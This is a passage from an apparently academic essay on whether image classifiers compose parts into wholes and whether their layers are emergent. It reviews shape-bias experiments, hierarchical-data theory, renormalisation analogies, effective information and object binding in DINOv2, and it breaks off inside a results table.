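In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks classify images more by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG.

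In the GoogLeNet design, also called InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found units for curves, dogs' heads, and cars with windows above wheels. A network can evidently contain features with arranged parts and still give the label that matches the texture.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the preference depends on training. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. BagNets trained on them did much worse, as the percentages of images with the correct label among the top five show:

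| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on repainted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 must therefore be able to use structures wider than 33 pixels when the task requires them, though ImageNet required them much less. This agrees with the finding by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues that networks learn features for parts to the extent that their task needs them.

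### Local and global shape

"Shape" can mean the curve of an ear or the outline of a whole animal, and early experiments gave conflicting results partly because they tested different things. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and matched several sets of human shape judgements. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, argued that such networks are sensitive only to local shape.

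Baker and colleagues filled silhouettes with the surface texture of other objects. Shape appeared to influence the classification of some artefacts but had little or no effect for animals. Networks correctly classified some plain silhouettes but couldn't classify outlines or glass figurines. To separate local from global shape, the researchers took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and rearranged the parts, which preserved many local edges but destroyed the overall shape. They also made silhouettes in which they disrupted the local edges but preserved the overall shape. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, summarises all these tests as showing that the networks clearly have access to local contours but seem to have none to global shape.

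Silhouettes and glass figurines look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so some of these failures may be due more to unfamiliar images than to an inability to use shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises further objections to the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The repainted pictures contain pieces of contour from the texture image, so they don't test texture alone. The texture also fills the background, so it covers more area than the shape. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

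Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the tiles. To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail while keeping strong edges. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 images in 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each kept, for a selection of the networks:

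| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| CLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

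The ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy when fine texture was removed but lost almost three quarters of it when the tiles were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training or designs can reduce this reliance considerably, though not in every network.

The disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is partly about what "texture" means. They define a texture by statistics that stay the same across a region, and they allow it to contain small shapes, so many bottles side by side make a "bottle texture". Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would count as texture under that definition.

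The shuffling results are also compatible with adding up local evidence. In a 224-pixel image, a 6 by 6 grid has tiles about 37 pixels wide, and only about 2% of all 33-pixel patches fit inside a single tile. With a 3 by 3 grid, more than 40% do. A classifier that only added up evidence from 33-pixel patches would therefore also lose most of its intact patches in the finer shuffle and keep many of them in the coarser one. The results support the step from edges to local shapes in part-whole composition, but they provide little support for the step from parts to objects, since ResNet-50 loses only 17% of its accuracy in the coarser shuffle, which moves whole ninths of the image.

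But people can perceive arrangement, and they still kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the tiles were shuffled. One tile showing a dog's face is enough to recognise a dog. Burgert and colleagues also chose mainly images that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence, which probably favours pictures with such obvious clues. A classifier that does well on these shuffled pictures may still be able to use arrangement, even though it doesn't need to here. Shuffling also adds artificial borders, and some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, which may have prepared those networks for the test.

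### The same pieces in two arrangements

Testing whether a network can use arrangement requires images in which nothing else gives the answer. Nicholas Baker and James Elder tried to make such images in 2022 by flipping the lower half of silhouettes. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) that the flip changes nothing if the shape is symmetric, and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences.

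Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square tiles, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed for 1 pair in 81 (about 1.2%). Weakening a network's response to texture can't raise this score by itself, though it can raise the share of shape answers in the test by Geirhos and colleagues.

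They tested 86 trained networks. The results for a few of them show how widely the scores varied:

| Network | Training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Category labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Category labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Category labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Images with captions | 77.8% |

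The best networks came close to human performance. High accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee a high score, since the ViT and SigLIP networks in the table score differently despite similar ImageNet accuracies (76.4% and 75.0%). Training on repainted images greatly increased the share of shape answers but had little or no effect on performance on the anagrams. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues retrained probably learned to use larger fragments without learning much about how whole objects are arranged.

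Networks might solve the anagrams using the borders where tiles meet, since these differ between the two pictures. Doshi and colleagues cite the near-chance scores of BagNets as evidence against this, but those scores rule out only border features up to 33 pixels wide, and each tile is about twice that width.

An experiment inside DINOv2 gives better evidence. A transformer combines information from different patches of an image through a step called attention. When Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in the middle layers to patches at most one or two positions away, DINOv2's anagram score dropped sharply. When they allowed attention only to more distant patches, the score hardly changed. The supervised ViT depended less on distant patches.

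Comparing activations between pictures gives a similar result. In ResNet-50, activations for two pictures made of the same tiles remained more alike than those for two pictures of the same animal, through the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring transformer trained with captions, shared tiles affected similarity in the early layers, but by the last layer only the category did.

The sequence of training images may also affect what a network learns about shape. *Computational origins of shape perception* trained models on the visual experience of human adults and newborn chicks, and found that diverse views linked in time drove the models to learn shape. In *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026) studied models that recognise objects from point clouds, which show an object as scattered points in space. They separately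 changed the local geometry and the configuration of parts, and their title attributes human-like processing to hierarchical abstraction. This fits the idea that composition over several levels matters for global shape, but point-cloud models provide only indirect evidence about classifiers of photographs.

Success on the anagrams does not prove that a network composes wholes from parts. Doshi and colleagues say their test concerns the configuration of whole objects and doesn't directly examine composition from parts. The tiles are arbitrary squares, and the same dark patch might be part of a wolf's leg in one picture and part of an elephant's ear in the other. A network that classifies both pictures correctly may first detect a leg or an ear and then combine it with other parts, or it may recognise the overall outline without separate features for legs or ears.

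Doshi and colleagues suggest that the middle layers revise the representation of each patch based on the other patches. The next layer computes new activations for a patch from the lower layer's activations for that patch and its surroundings, using a rule that is fixed once training ends. The patch's representation therefore changes from one layer to the next, but the activations in the lower layer don't change. This difference between layers may make the patches, unlike the car unit's window detector, seem to change when they enter a whole, as Humphreys's transformational emergence requires.

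## Evidence from mathematical theory and synthetic data

Nobody has a complete list of the parts in a photograph, so experiments on photographs can't fully distinguish a network that combines parts from one that relies on other clues. Theorists avoid this problem by choosing the parts themselves. They study functions built from smaller functions, or artificial data that follow known rules, and work out what a network needs to learn them. The results are more definite than most findings about trained classifiers, but they apply to photographs only as far as photographs resemble the artificial data.

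### Why depth suits functions made of local pieces

Take a function of eight numbers with this structure:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = g₇(g₅(g₁(x₁, x₂), g₂(x₃, x₄)), g₆(g₃(x₅, x₆), g₄(x₇, x₈)))

Although f depends on all eight inputs, each of its seven pieces takes only two. Functions of this kind are hierarchically local. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2017), in *When and Why Are Deep Networks Better Than Shallow Ones?*, asked how large a network has to be to approximate them with an error of at most ε. They compared shallow networks, which have one layer of units between input and output, with deep networks whose connections follow the tree. For d inputs and pieces with bounded slopes, the sizes that guarantee this accuracy are, leaving out constant factors:

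shallow: (1/ε)^d
deep: (d − 1) × (1/ε)²

With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, the formulas give 100 million for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one. The shallow network has to approximate f as a general function of eight variables, while the deep network only has to approximate seven functions of two variables. *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* (Deza, Liao and colleagues, 2020) stresses that this advantage comes from locality at each level. Using the same weights at every position also helps, but the gain is not exponential.

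The theorem guarantees that a good deep network of this size exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. It also concerns functional composition with restricted connections, where the pieces g can be any reasonably smooth functions of two inputs and need not correspond to parts of anything.

Depth can help even where there are no local pieces. The function t(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so it has one peak. Applying t to its own output gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number. Twenty layers of two units each produce about half a million peaks. A network with a single hidden layer would need about a million units to do the same, because each unit adds only one bend to the curve. Matus Telgarsky used functions like this in a 2016 proof that depth matters. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in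 *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, point out that his result depends on such extreme oscillations and concerns only approximation. Applying t repeatedly does not involve combining parts into wholes, so the success of deep networks is not in itself evidence that they combine parts.

### Scrambling images to remove locality

Deza and colleagues tested which visual tasks depend on local structure. They rearranged the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image in the same way, then trained and tested networks on the results. The rearrangement loses no information, so it should make no difference to a fully connected network, whose units take input from every pixel. But a convolutional network should perform worse, because its filters no longer cover pixels that were neighbours in the original image.

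Results on object recognition matched this prediction. An 11-layer VGG network beat all the fully connected networks on intact images, including two with the same number of adjustable weights. Its advantage shrank with more scrambling, and on fully scrambled images it did no better than those two. On intact images, even a three-layer convolutional network with about 6,000 weights roughly matched fully connected networks that had far more.

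Two other tasks gave different results. In one, networks had to recognise a category from a texture made from a photograph of that category. Convolutional networks did slightly better, but scrambling hardly affected any network. In the other, networks had to estimate an image's average colour, which a single weighted sum can compute exactly. A wide, shallow, fully connected network made the smallest errors, and a deep, fully connected one made the largest.

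The experiment is good evidence that convolutional networks use local structure to recognise objects, but it doesn't show that they build objects from arranged parts. A BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, would also do badly on scrambled images, because scrambling destroys the patches. The texture result is puzzling because scrambling should have made textures, which consist largely of relations between nearby pixels, harder to recognise. The textures kept the colours of the original photographs, so colour may have been enough to guess many of the categories.

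### Data with known parts

A theorem about the size of a network leaves open how many examples it needs. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied this question with artificial data from what they call the Random Hierarchy Model. In this model, a class generates high-level parts, each part generates smaller parts, and so on down to the symbols that the network receives. Five numbers define a task:

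| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n_c | Number of classes |
| L | Number of levels of rules |
| s | Number of smaller parts in each alternative |
| m | Number of alternatives for each class or part |
| v | Number of different symbols at each level |

Alternatives for the same part are synonyms, roughly as an open eye and a closed eye are both eyes. Cagnetta and colleagues drew the rules at random and then kept them fixed. No two parts share an alternative, so the input determines every hidden part. The order of the smaller parts also matters, as arrangement does in part-whole composition.

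An invented case with n_c = 2, L = 2, s = 2, m = 2 and v = 3 shows how the model works:

| Class or part | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | A B | C A |
| Class 2 | B C | A C |
| A | a b | c a |
| B | b b | a c |
| C | c b | b a |

An example of class 1 is generated by choosing one of the class's alternatives, say A B, then replacing A with "ca" and B with "bb". The network receives "cabb" and the label "class 1", but never A or B. Each class has one two-way choice at the top and two below it, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs.

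In general, an input consists of d = s^L symbols, and the number of possible inputs is n_c × m^((d − 1)/(s − 1)). Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of examples and counted a task as learned when the error on new inputs fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. Deep convolutional networks needed about

P* = n_c × m^L

examples. Networks with only two layers needed a number proportional to that of all possible inputs. Suppose there are 10 classes, 10 alternatives, three levels and two smaller parts per alternative. There are then 100 million possible inputs, of which a deep network needs about 10,000, while a shallow one needs a fixed share of the 100 million.

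Deep networks trained in a way that hardly changes their features did as badly as shallow ones, so depth alone was not enough.

### How layers come to treat synonyms alike

In the small case above, one can count how often each possible first pair of symbols belongs to class 1:

| First two symbols | Hidden part | Share in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ab or ca | A | 50% |
| bb or ac | B | 0% |
| cb or ba | C | 100% |

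Synonyms have the same share because the class depends on the hidden part, not on which alternative represents it. A learner can therefore group "ab" with "ca" without observing A.

Cagnetta and colleagues showed that a single training step can do this in a simplified network. Each unit has one weight for every possible pair. In the first step, the weight for a pair changes in proportion to

sum over classes α of a_α × [N(pair, α) − N(pair)/n_c]

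where N(pair, α) is how often the pair occurs in class α, N(pair) is how often it occurs overall, and a_α is the weight from the unit to the score for α. With enough data, "ab" and "ca" have the same counts in each class, so their weights change by the same amount and the unit responds equally to both.

With little data, chance differences between the counts hide this pattern. Relative to the average count, the real differences between pairs that are not synonyms have a typical size of √(mv/m^L), and the chance errors have a typical size of √(n_c × mv/P), where P is the number of examples. Setting the two equal gives P = n_c × m^L, the same law found in the experiments. When the rules were changed so that every pair occurred equally often in every class, deep networks mostly stayed close to chance accuracy, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

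Once a layer treats synonyms alike, the next layer has a shorter version of the same problem. In the small case, it has to learn that A B and C A both mean class 1. To test whether layers treat synonyms alike, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced all the lowest-level groups in an input with synonyms. They measured how much each layer's activations changed, relative to how much they differed between two unrelated inputs. In trained networks, the activations were insensitive to these replacements from the second layer on, to synonym replacements one level higher from the third layer on, and so forth.

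This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce a hierarchy of features when the data contain one. It is also a concrete example of autonomy, which Humphreys listed among the reasons layers look emergent, because the second layer's activations stay nearly the same when "ca" replaces "ab".

It is harder to tell whether photographs have this structure. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 would require between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples if it had three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per part, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose these values because they seemed reasonable, and the estimate changes a lot with the number of synonyms, so the agreement is weak evidence.

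### Later versions of the model

In the original model, all synonyms are equally common, so a network learns them at about the same time and its error drops abruptly. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) makes some synonyms much rarer than others at one level, with the k-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). After an initial phase whose length depends on the hierarchy, classification error falls gradually, in proportion to P^(−a/(1+a)), where P is the number of training examples. If a is 1, four times as many examples halve the error. This gradual decline is closer to how real networks improve with data.

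The same paper mentions an important limit found in earlier experiments. When language data fit both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical explanation, networks didn't consistently prefer the hierarchical one. Photographs often fit both kinds of explanation too, since a network can recognise a dog from the arrangement of its parts or from its fur.

Other extensions replaced class labels with the task of predicting missing parts of the input. The number of examples depends strongly on what the network has to predict. The last column of this table assumes L = 5, m = 10 and v = n_c = 20 and ignores constant factors:

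| Training task | Examples needed | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the class | n_c × m^L | 2 million |
| Predict hidden input symbols | v × m^(L+1) | 20 million |
| Predict the network's own features | v × m³ | 20,000 |

The last row comes from Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*. They proved the result for an algorithm that groups synonyms level by level, and found the same dependence on m in experiments with data2vec, a method in which a network predicts its own features for hidden parts of the input. The number doesn't grow with depth, apart from logarithmic factors, because features at the same level are only a few rules apart. The signal needed to predict a class or an input symbol passes through more rules, and each rule weakens it by a factor that depends on m. They note that their data, unlike natural images, have a fixed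 tree and unambiguous rules.

The network's design also affects how quickly it learns. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of a sequence. To learn hidden parts ℓ levels above the input, convolutional networks needed about m^(ℓ+2) examples and transformers about m^(2ℓ+1). With m = 10 synonyms per part, transformers would need 100 times as many examples at the third level. Networks with local filters but separate weights at every position at first improved like convolutional networks, then slowed down like transformers. Sharing weights therefore greatly helped learning in this task, although in the approximation theorem the main advantage comes from locality.

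Two recent papers give proofs instead of approximate arguments. Ren and colleagues proved that a convolutional network with L layers can learn the Random Hierarchy Model from roughly m^L examples, using only inputs and class labels. The network learns substitutes for the hidden parts that are good enough for the next layer, though it does not recover the exact parts. The proof assumes that the filters match the groups of symbols in the data and that the layers are trained one at a time. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for residual networks that are not given the hierarchy in advance, but the training labels include simpler concepts as well as complex ones, as if every picture of a car also had labels for windows and wheels. ImageNet does not label the parts of its objects.

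### From artificial symbols to images

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, compared their theory with photographs. They added noise to an ImageNet photograph, removed it with a diffusion model (a network that generates images by gradually removing noise), and compared the new image with the original. For hierarchical data, their theory predicts that the class changes suddenly at some level of noise, while low-level features change gradually, so that some survive in an image of a different class.

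To measure this, they ran both images through ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, and compared the activations in each layer. With little noise, activations in the early layers changed most. About halfway to pure noise, the similarity of the final scores dropped sharply, and beyond that point the early layers were the most similar. In one example, a leopard turned into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. With more noise, it turned into a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

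The sudden change fits a hierarchy well, and Sclocchi and colleagues report that simpler models of data with no hierarchy can't reproduce their main observations. But they took it as established that deeper layers represent more complex features, and used the layers as a stand-in for the levels of the hierarchy. The experiment is therefore better evidence about images than about how a classifier computes its features. The early layers could stay similar because the images share colours and textures, even if the later layers didn't combine eyes and ears into a head.

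Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, tested a related prediction by training diffusion models on artificial data. The models learned to follow the lowest-level rules first and needed about m^(ℓ+1) examples to learn the rules at level ℓ. After an intermediate amount of training, they produced data that made sense locally but not as a whole. The researchers report the same pattern in models trained on ImageNet, where increasingly large regions became coherent as training went on.

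### Which layers settle first

The textbook account suggests that a network learns its layers from the bottom up. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared each layer during training with its final state and found that the lower layers of their image classifiers reached their final representations first. This order doesn't show that the lower layers learn independently of the higher ones. A higher layer can hardly settle while its inputs are still changing, so it would be expected to finish later even if it had shaped what the lower layers learned throughout training.

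The theory contains both possibilities. In the setting that Ren and colleagues studied, one can train the lowest layer, freeze it, and continue upwards. They give three conditions that make this possible:

1. The label is correlated with the lower-level parts.
2. Fitting the label doesn't lead a lower layer to absorb things that belong to a higher level.
3. Fitting the label gives the lower layer features that the next layer can use.

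Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's *Backward Feature Correction*, first released in 2020, analyses a case where the second condition fails. They argue that lower layers initially learn features with errors, and that training the higher layers at the same time corrects those errors.

A small example shows how this can work. Let u and v each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the correct output be y = u + 0.5uv. Suppose the lower layer should supply u, and a higher layer should add the product term. If the lower layer learns alone and can compute only weighted sums, its best approximation of y is

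1.25u + 0.25v − 0.125

At first, the lower layer mixes some of v into a feature that should contain only u, because v helps predict the missing product, 0.5uv. Once a higher layer supplies this product, only u remains to be explained, and further training removes v from the lower feature. Freezing the lower layer too early would make the error permanent.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved their result for networks that learn compositions of quadratic functions, using a training algorithm that Ren and colleagues describe as highly specialised. Ren and colleagues' own proof requires layer-by-layer training, so neither proof covers the usual way of training a classifier on photographs. But ordinary training changes all layers together, and backward correction could work through the same influence that the car unit has on its window detector during training.

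### Networks with parts built in

Some researchers build part-whole composition into a network's design instead of waiting for it to develop. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) replaces single units with capsules, small groups of units whose joint output is a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and orientation. Each capsule for a part predicts the properties of the whole. A wheel capsule might predict a car centred slightly above the wheel, and a window capsule a car centred slightly below the window. The capsule for the car becomes active if these predictions agree, which they don't if the window is below the wheel.

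This capsule network design reached an error rate of 0.25% on handwritten digits, close to the best results at the time. On CIFAR-10, seven such networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as early convolutional networks and much worse than the best ones of 2017. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) found that many capsules become inactive during training and that the networks do not form the intended tree of parts and wholes. Designing a network to compose parts into wholes evidently doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do so.

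Explicit parts have been more useful for partly hidden objects. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) combined the features of an ordinary network with an explicit model of where each object's parts should be. The model can treat a region that fits none of the expected parts as something in front of the object. It classified partly hidden objects much better than standard networks, even without training on such objects. This bears on Humphreys's worry about occlusion because it shows that composition from parts need not fail when one part is missing.

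Ordinary networks do better than capsule networks on standard tests, but that may be because capsules are hard to train. The accuracy of ordinary networks shows that a network can get good results without explicit part-whole structure built in, which agrees with the findings for BagNets.

### Layers as coarse-graining

Some researchers have used ideas from physics to make the claim of emergence between layers precise. The renormalisation group is a method for finding which features of a physical system matter on large scales. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom has a spin that points up or down. A physicist divides the spins into blocks, replaces each block with a single spin that follows the majority, works out how the new spins interact, and repeats. Each step discards detail, much as pooling does in a classifier.

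Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An Exact Mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, related this method to restricted Boltzmann machines. These are networks with a visible and a hidden layer that learn how probable different inputs are. Let H(v) be the energy of a pattern v of the original spins, whose probability is proportional to e^(−H(v)). In a version of the method by the physicist Leo Kadanoff, the energy H′(h) of a pattern h of the new spins follows from

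e^(−H′(h)) = sum over v of e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

where T is a function that links the old spins to the new ones. A restricted Boltzmann machine gives a visible pattern v and a hidden pattern h a joint probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)). If one sets T(v,h) = H(v) − E(v,h), then H(v) cancels out, and the right-hand side becomes the sum of e^(−E(v,h)) over v. This sum determines how probable the machine considers each hidden pattern, so its hidden units play the part of the new spins.

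Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack of these machines on a simulated magnet with 1,600 spins, using layers of 400, 100 and 25 hidden units. The units came to respond to compact blocks of spins, although the training did not specify this structure.

The experiment is more informative than the formula because the substitution works for any weights, including random ones. The mapping alone therefore shows as little about what a network has learned as functional composition does. The coarse-graining is exact only if the sum of e^(T(v,h)) over h is 1 for every v, which means the machine has to reproduce the probabilities of the original spins.

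Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017) objected that the renormalisation group has little to do with finding patterns in unlabelled data. They argued that it resembles supervised learning, because physicists must first decide which features to preserve, usually those on large scales. An early version of the paper also offered a counterexample to the mapping. Schwab and Mehta replied in a 2016 comment that the counterexample was compatible with the mapping and that the criticism misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure. Their reply defends the mathematics, but the choice of which features to preserve remains important for image classifiers. Identifying a dog's breed, for example, may depend on the fine structure of its coat, while a large patch of sky behind the dog is irrelevant.

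Under this approach, a layer would count as emergent if its variables followed laws of their own that were insensitive to most details of the layers below. Block spins are a good example, but they differ from part-whole composition because rearranging the spins within a block doesn't change the majority, whereas swapping a window and a wheel changes the output of the car unit C. Favero and colleagues make a similar comparison, suggesting that grouping synonyms by their context generalises the renormalisation group, which usually obtains its new variables by simple pooling. Grouping by context could preserve the arrangement of parts, but it brings back the composition that Humphreys used as an argument against emergence.

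### Effective information

Erik Hoel has proposed a measure of emergence that doesn't depend on physics. It starts from effective information, which measures how much a system's output reveals about its input when someone sets the input to each possible state equally often. Hoel calls a system causally emergent if describing it with fewer, larger-scale states raises its effective information.

The car unit shows what this measure would count as emergent. It gives 1 for only one of the 16 combinations of its four detectors. With all 16 equally common, the effective information is

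(1/16) × log₂(16) + (15/16) × log₂(16/15) ≈ 0.34 bits

The input can also be described with only two states, "window above wheel and nothing else" and "anything else". If both are equally common, we can tell from the output which one occurred, so the effective information is 1 bit. By Hoel's criterion, the car unit is causally emergent under this description, even though it is composed of parts and a single formula explains all its outputs.

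The result has little to do with cars, because any unit that outputs 1 for one combination in 16 and 0 for the rest would have the same two values. The increase also comes partly from the measure itself, because the car arrangement accounts for one sixteenth of the cases in the detailed description and half of them in the simpler one. Someone who thinks emergence requires more than a useful summary of the input could reasonably reject the criterion.

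Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, measured effective information in the layers of trained networks. They calculated it as sensitivity minus degeneracy, where sensitivity is how well individual connections transmit changes and degeneracy is how much the connections' effects overlap. They used these measures to track how the layers became different from one another during training. A claim of causal emergence would also require comparing descriptions of the same layer at different scales.

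Their networks were small and solved simple tasks, such as sorting irises by their measurements and recognising handwritten digits. Mehta and Schwab's stack of machines modelled a magnet. Neither paper tested anything like a full-size image classifier, for which effective information would be very hard to compute. The last convolutional layer of VGG has 100,352 activations per image, which would give 2 to the power of 100,352 possible states even if each activation could only be on or off. Researchers would have to rely on samples or study small groups of units. Most of the states would also never occur for any photograph, so a high effective information score might describe how the layer responds to activations that no image produces.

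## Evidence from networks trained without labels

In his comments on *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, Humphreys hoped for an unsupervised network whose inner representations are compositional, have no natural counterpart among existing linguistic concepts, and can still be given a stable interpretation. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, come close, but InceptionV1 was trained with labels. Researchers have since trained large image networks without human labels and studied one of them, DINOv2, in some detail.

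### How DINOv2 learns

A self-supervised network gets its training goal from the images themselves. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes two such goals for DINOv2. For the first, the training program makes several altered versions of a photograph, such as different crops, and feeds them to two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher. Each copy distributes a total score of 1 over 128,000 prototypes, which are learned reference patterns without names. Training changes the student's weights to bring its scores closer to the teacher's, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. For the second goal, the program hides some patches of the image from the student, which has to predict the teacher's scores for them. An extra term in the training keeps the network from producing similar outputs for all images.

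If one crop shows a dog's head and another shows its legs, the student network does better when it represents both as parts of a dog. Features for objects can therefore be useful even when no one has labelled the objects. However, people choose the training photographs, and they mostly photograph things they have words for.

DINOv2 doesn't output categories, so to classify images with it, researchers freeze its weights and train a weighted sum of its activations on labelled photographs. The labels affect only the weighted sum, so the network's features are still learned without labels.

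### Layers that add to a running sum

DINOv2 is a vision transformer. It cuts a 224-pixel image into 256 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers (768 in the medium-sized version), which includes information about the patch's position. It also has a few extra lists that belong to no patch. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer updates the lists h in two steps:

s = h + A(h)
h′ = s + F(s)

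Here A is attention, which exchanges information between patches, and F is a small network that processes each patch separately. Attention has several parallel parts, called heads. For patch i, one head computes a weighted average of values v from all the patches:

yᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + αᵢ₃v₃ + …

The weights α are positive, add up to one, and depend on how well the patches match according to a learned comparison.

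In VGG, each unit receives input from a small region of the layer below, and each layer's output replaces its input. In DINOv2, a patch can draw on the entire image from the first layer, so early features need not be small. Each DINOv2 layer also adds its output to a running sum, so layer 20 can use a wheel feature added by layer 4 even if the layers in between did not use it. ResNets also have running sums, but their filters are local. *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations* (Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found the layers of vision transformers to be much more similar to one another than those of convolutional networks.

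Each layer therefore builds on the one below only in a looser sense here. Much of what a layer contains is carried over from earlier layers, and a feature for a whole may combine parts that the network computed at several depths. Functional composition still holds, but finding part-whole composition requires tracing individual features rather than comparing neighbouring layers.

### Which patches belong to the same object

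When two dogs stand side by side, a network that builds heads from parts must combine each muzzle with the ears of the same dog. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether transformers represent which patches belong together. They froze each network and trained a probe, a small classifier that receives the activations of two patches and predicts whether both lie on the same object. The correct answers came from outlines that people had drawn around the objects in photographs.

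The best probe multiplied entries of one patch's list by entries of the other's and took a weighted sum of the products. To see why products help, suppose one number in each list is 1 for patches on the left dog and −1 for patches on the right dog. The product of two patches' numbers is then 1 for the same dog and −1 for different dogs. Adding the numbers instead gives 2 or −2 for the same dog and 0 for different dogs, so no single cut-off on the sum separates the cases.

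Always answering "different" would be correct 72.6% of the time. The table gives each network's accuracy in its best layer:

| Network | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Images without labels | 90.2% |
| ViT-L | Category labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Images without labels, by filling in hidden parts | 76.3% |

MAE's low score suggests that the ability depends on the training objective and that the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce it. The supervised network's score shows that training with labels doesn't prevent it.

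The probe also did better than one that assigned each patch to a category and compared the categories, so DINOv2 represents more than the category of the object in each patch. In a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, early layers grouped similar surfaces and middle layers grouped the patches of each object. Later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

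To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues took the component of each activation that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches in layer 18. They then retrained the readouts that outline objects. The scores in the middle columns measure overlap with human outlines, as percentages:

| Patches shuffled | Outlining kinds of object | Outlining individual objects | Error on DINOv2's own training goal |
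|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |

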